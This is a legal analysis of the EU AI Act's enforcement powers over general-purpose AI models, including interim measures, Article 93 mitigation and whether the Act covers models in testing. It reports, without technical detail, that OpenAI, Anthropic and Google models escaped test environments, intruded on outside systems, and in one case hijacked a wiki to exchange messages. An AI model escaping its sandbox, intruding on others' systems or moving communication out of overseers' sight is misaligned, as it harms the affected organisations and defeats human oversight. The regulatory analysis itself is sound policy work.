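Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding of infringement, meaning that a first look at the evidence suggests the provider broke the Act. The measures can include preventing the provider from making the model available on the market.

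These conditions differ from those for mitigation under Article 93, where the Commission needs an evaluation but does not have to find an infringement. In the earlier example, a model can help people attack hospital networks. If hospitals reported attacks and the provider's own documents showed that it had never assessed this risk, the Commission could order the provider to suspend the model without waiting for an evaluation. If the provider had done every required assessment and put every required safeguard in place, Article 5(3) would not apply, however serious the danger.

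Like Article 93, the power may be of little use before a model's first release, because the provider may not yet have any duties that it could breach. A possible exception is the duty to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, which can arise before release.

Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an interim measure. The Commission can order new measures only before proceedings open, and the article does not specify what happens to existing ones after that. Uuk supported the power as a precaution against harm that spreads quickly through products built on a model, but called the cutoff arbitrary and unsuccessfully asked the Commission to remove it. The cutoff could soon matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, since *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that proceedings against them could open in December or January. The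 Commission could still use Article 93 in an emergency after proceedings open.

### Whether interim measures are lawful

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3). It argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation allow such orders only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a power that the underlying law lacks. It also objected that providers had no right to be heard, that an order could disrupt many products built on the model, and that compliance could be technically impossible for open-source models. If the Commission kept the power, CCIA Europe wanted it to add a hearing and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission did neither. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the same conditions in the draft as those in the final text.

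The objection about legal basis is the strongest. Under EU law, an implementing act can set out how to apply legislation but cannot amend or supplement it. The Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Article 5(3) applies before those proceedings begin, and an order to stop supplying a model is hard to describe as a procedural arrangement. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, itself gives the Commission the power to order interim measures.

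The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already contains the power. Article 93(1)(c) allows market restrictions on models, contrary to CCIA Europe's suggestion that the Act allows them only on AI systems. Read literally, it requires neither an evaluation nor an infringement. On that reading, Article 5(3) would only describe an urgent use of the power and add conditions to it. The reply is weaker if point (c) is a last resort for the problems in points (a) and (b), because Article 5(3) would then let the Commission act on breaches and risks that those points do not cover.

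Article 101 does not list refusal of an interim measure as a ground for a fine. If an interim measure is a kind of Article 93 measure, the Commission can fine a provider for refusing it. If it is a separate power, the Commission has no clear basis for such a fine, but it could still pursue the original infringement.

Article 94 partly addresses CCIA Europe's concern about hearings, because the right to be heard applies even if the Procedural Regulation does not repeat it. But that right has an exception for urgent cases, and the Commission can order interim measures only in urgent cases, so a provider may have to suspend its model before it can argue its case.

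The practical objections are a better reason to keep orders narrow than to delete the power. For example, the Commission could require a provider to disable one dangerous function and leave the rest of the model available to the companies that depend on it. CCIA Europe is largely right about open models, since an order would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

A provider that receives an interim order can ask the EU courts to annul it and argue that Article 5(3) is unlawful. Even if the provider won, the Commission could try to restrict the model again under Article 93(1)(c), so the court might also have to decide how far that power extends.

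## The first enforcement steps, August to December 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed a serious security breach. Models OpenAI was testing had left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. As the powers took effect, the Commission listed loss of control and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks covered by the rules, Fortune (2026) reported. By 6 December the Commission had questioned both companies but had not announced a structured dialogue, an evaluation or a measure under Article 93.

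### From the first requests to possible proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The title recalls EU competition law, where a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring it. To compel a reply, the Commission must issue a formal decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which a provider that does not reply can be fined only after a second request. Article 101 itself does not require a second request.

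Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them in the months before. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

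On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had escaped. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent information requests. Also on 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. She did not name any company, and the topics were the same as in August, so she may not have been describing new requests. A later Bloomberg report dates the questions about the breaches to October.

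The Commission followed up in November. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

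On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If that account is complete, neither company had yet faced an evaluation or a measure. Opening proceedings would be the first step towards a fine but would not oblige either company to change anything.

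### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach publicly and also disclosed it to the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), so the EU did not learn of it only from a blog post. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the office, but does not establish whether it did so before the public announcement.

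OpenAI's record on other incidents is weaker. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws.

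Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relays a Reuters report in which Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident, though OpenAI may have filed late.

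Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act's definition covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that misuses an abandoned website may cause none of these. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, because it reported what appears to be its most serious incident but not the one at RubyGems. A narrow reading also weakens Article 93, because the AI Office can hardly evaluate a model for a danger it has not heard about. At an October meeting with Virkkunen, the scientific panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported and that leading companies are building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

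### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Commission's main legal problem is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. In August, Küsters similarly argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

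An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. It also says that the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it does not fit the law well. A model reaches the market through commercial supply, and a company that suffers a break-in has not received a product. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Gori also mentioned the EU's Product Liability Directive,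 which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori suggested that with AI, regulators may need to ask what the provider did to prevent the escape.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The wording of Article 55 supports this, because it lists development, placing on the market and use as sources of systemic risk. Article 2(8) would still exempt a model that was never released. But once a model is on the market, there seems to be no good reason to exclude a dangerous internal test of it from the provider's risk assessment.

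That distinction matters because OpenAI's breach involved both kinds of model. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, describes as a released product available in Europe. Another was an internal research model, which had the "broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The Commission therefore has its clearest legal basis for acting against GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have played the smaller part.

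Lawyers call the use of a model within the company that built it "internal deployment". Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use. The arguments for coverage rest on Article 2(1), which covers providers that put a system into service and, in some cases, systems whose output people use in the EU. The arguments against rest on Article 2(8) and on Article 2(6), the latter of which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Internal use can last a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company may never release a model that it uses to build later ones.

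Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties generally do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, provided that the model is not essential for a product or service and does not affect people's rights, according to the law firm Weil. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market. If OpenAI's research model helps to train or test commercial models, the Commission could argue that it is essential to a product. It could also argue that a break-in at a company with European customers affects those customers' rights. Both arguments are plausible, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot create a duty that the articles exclude.

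Bloomberg's sources describe another approach, which treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It focuses on the conduct of a provider that already has duties under the Act, rather than on the escaped model. This approach works best if the Commission can link the failure to a released model, for instance by showing that the company tested the escaped and released models in the same inadequate environment. The fact that the company has other products on the market would not be enough, because Article 55 concerns the risks of particular models.

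### How Article 93 could apply

The Commission has not explained how it would use Article 93 in these cases, so its options have to be inferred. Point (a) is of little use against the suspected failures in risk assessment, security and incident reporting, because these fall under Article 55, which it does not cover. It fits the copyright requests better. If one of the 30 or so companies still refuses to publish a training summary, the Commission can require it to comply with Article 53 without first conducting an evaluation. The first Article 93 measure could therefore concern missing documentation rather than escaped agents.

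Point (b) fits the incidents better, but the Commission would first have to evaluate a model. It can do this without waiting for more answers from the companies. The panel's October warnings could help justify an evaluation, although they were general concerns, not a qualified alert about a particular model. The dispute over reach would return when the Commission chose which model to evaluate, since OpenAI could contest an evaluation of its research model more easily than one of Sol.

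If the evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could require stronger isolation of test environments or better monitoring of agents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that measures could include restricting a model's internet access until the provider solves the safety problem. This would address the cause of the incidents more directly than removing a product from the market.

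Point (c) applies to models that are available on the market, so the Commission cannot withdraw a research model that OpenAI never supplied to anyone. It could restrict or withdraw Sol, but that would cut off paying customers because of something that happened in an internal test, and OpenAI could continue the same tests with another model. This would probably be disproportionate unless an evaluation showed that Sol was also dangerous when customers used it. Pandit sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but notes that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to a new one.

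Binding commitments could avoid much of this difficulty. In a structured dialogue, OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to isolate its tests, admit outside inspectors or report every escape, and the Commission could make those promises binding. A provider that volunteers such steps has less reason to contest whether the Act covers testing. According to Euractiv, the Commission was already discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other developers in September, which gives both sides a starting point for such commitments. However, the Commission would give up a chance to have the courts settle the Act's reach, and the same question would return with the next provider.

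Timing also favours a measure or commitments over a fine. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, when OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 but the Commission could not yet impose fines. EU law generally forbids a penalty that did not apply at the time of the conduct. A fine would be legally safer if it targeted failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI never corrected. Answers to the November questions about changes in safety practices could provide evidence of such failures. The date of the breach matters much less for a measure, because it would govern future conduct.

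### Pace and capacity

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pour Demain recommended far more, at least 160 supervisory staff for 2030, although supervision includes more than evaluation. Outside help may not close the gap quickly, because the pool of qualified independent evaluators is, in Christoph's view, even smaller than the AI Office's own team. Mätzler reports, however, that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

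Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, including evaluation, mitigation and recall. He wants the Commission to give the office the political backing, resources and expertise "to act immediately". Uuk said the first requests were necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

An open letter to the European Council, made up of the member states' leaders, went further in November. Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote it with the support of two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter calls on the EU to follow its information requests with every available step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. It also asks the EU to develop its own ways to check what providers report about their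 computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare.

The Commission denies that it lacks the necessary tools. In September a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and in Dublin Virkkunen promised "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She has also argued that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, which is why the EU is raising them in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. These statements do not address the complaint about staff.

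The Commission can reasonably defend its speed. Christoph recalls that the Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, with a larger and more experienced team. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would be roughly as fast. The Commission is more open to criticism for not having announced an evaluation, which it needs before it can require mitigation, while the models keep changing. By September, Google had also disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a security test.
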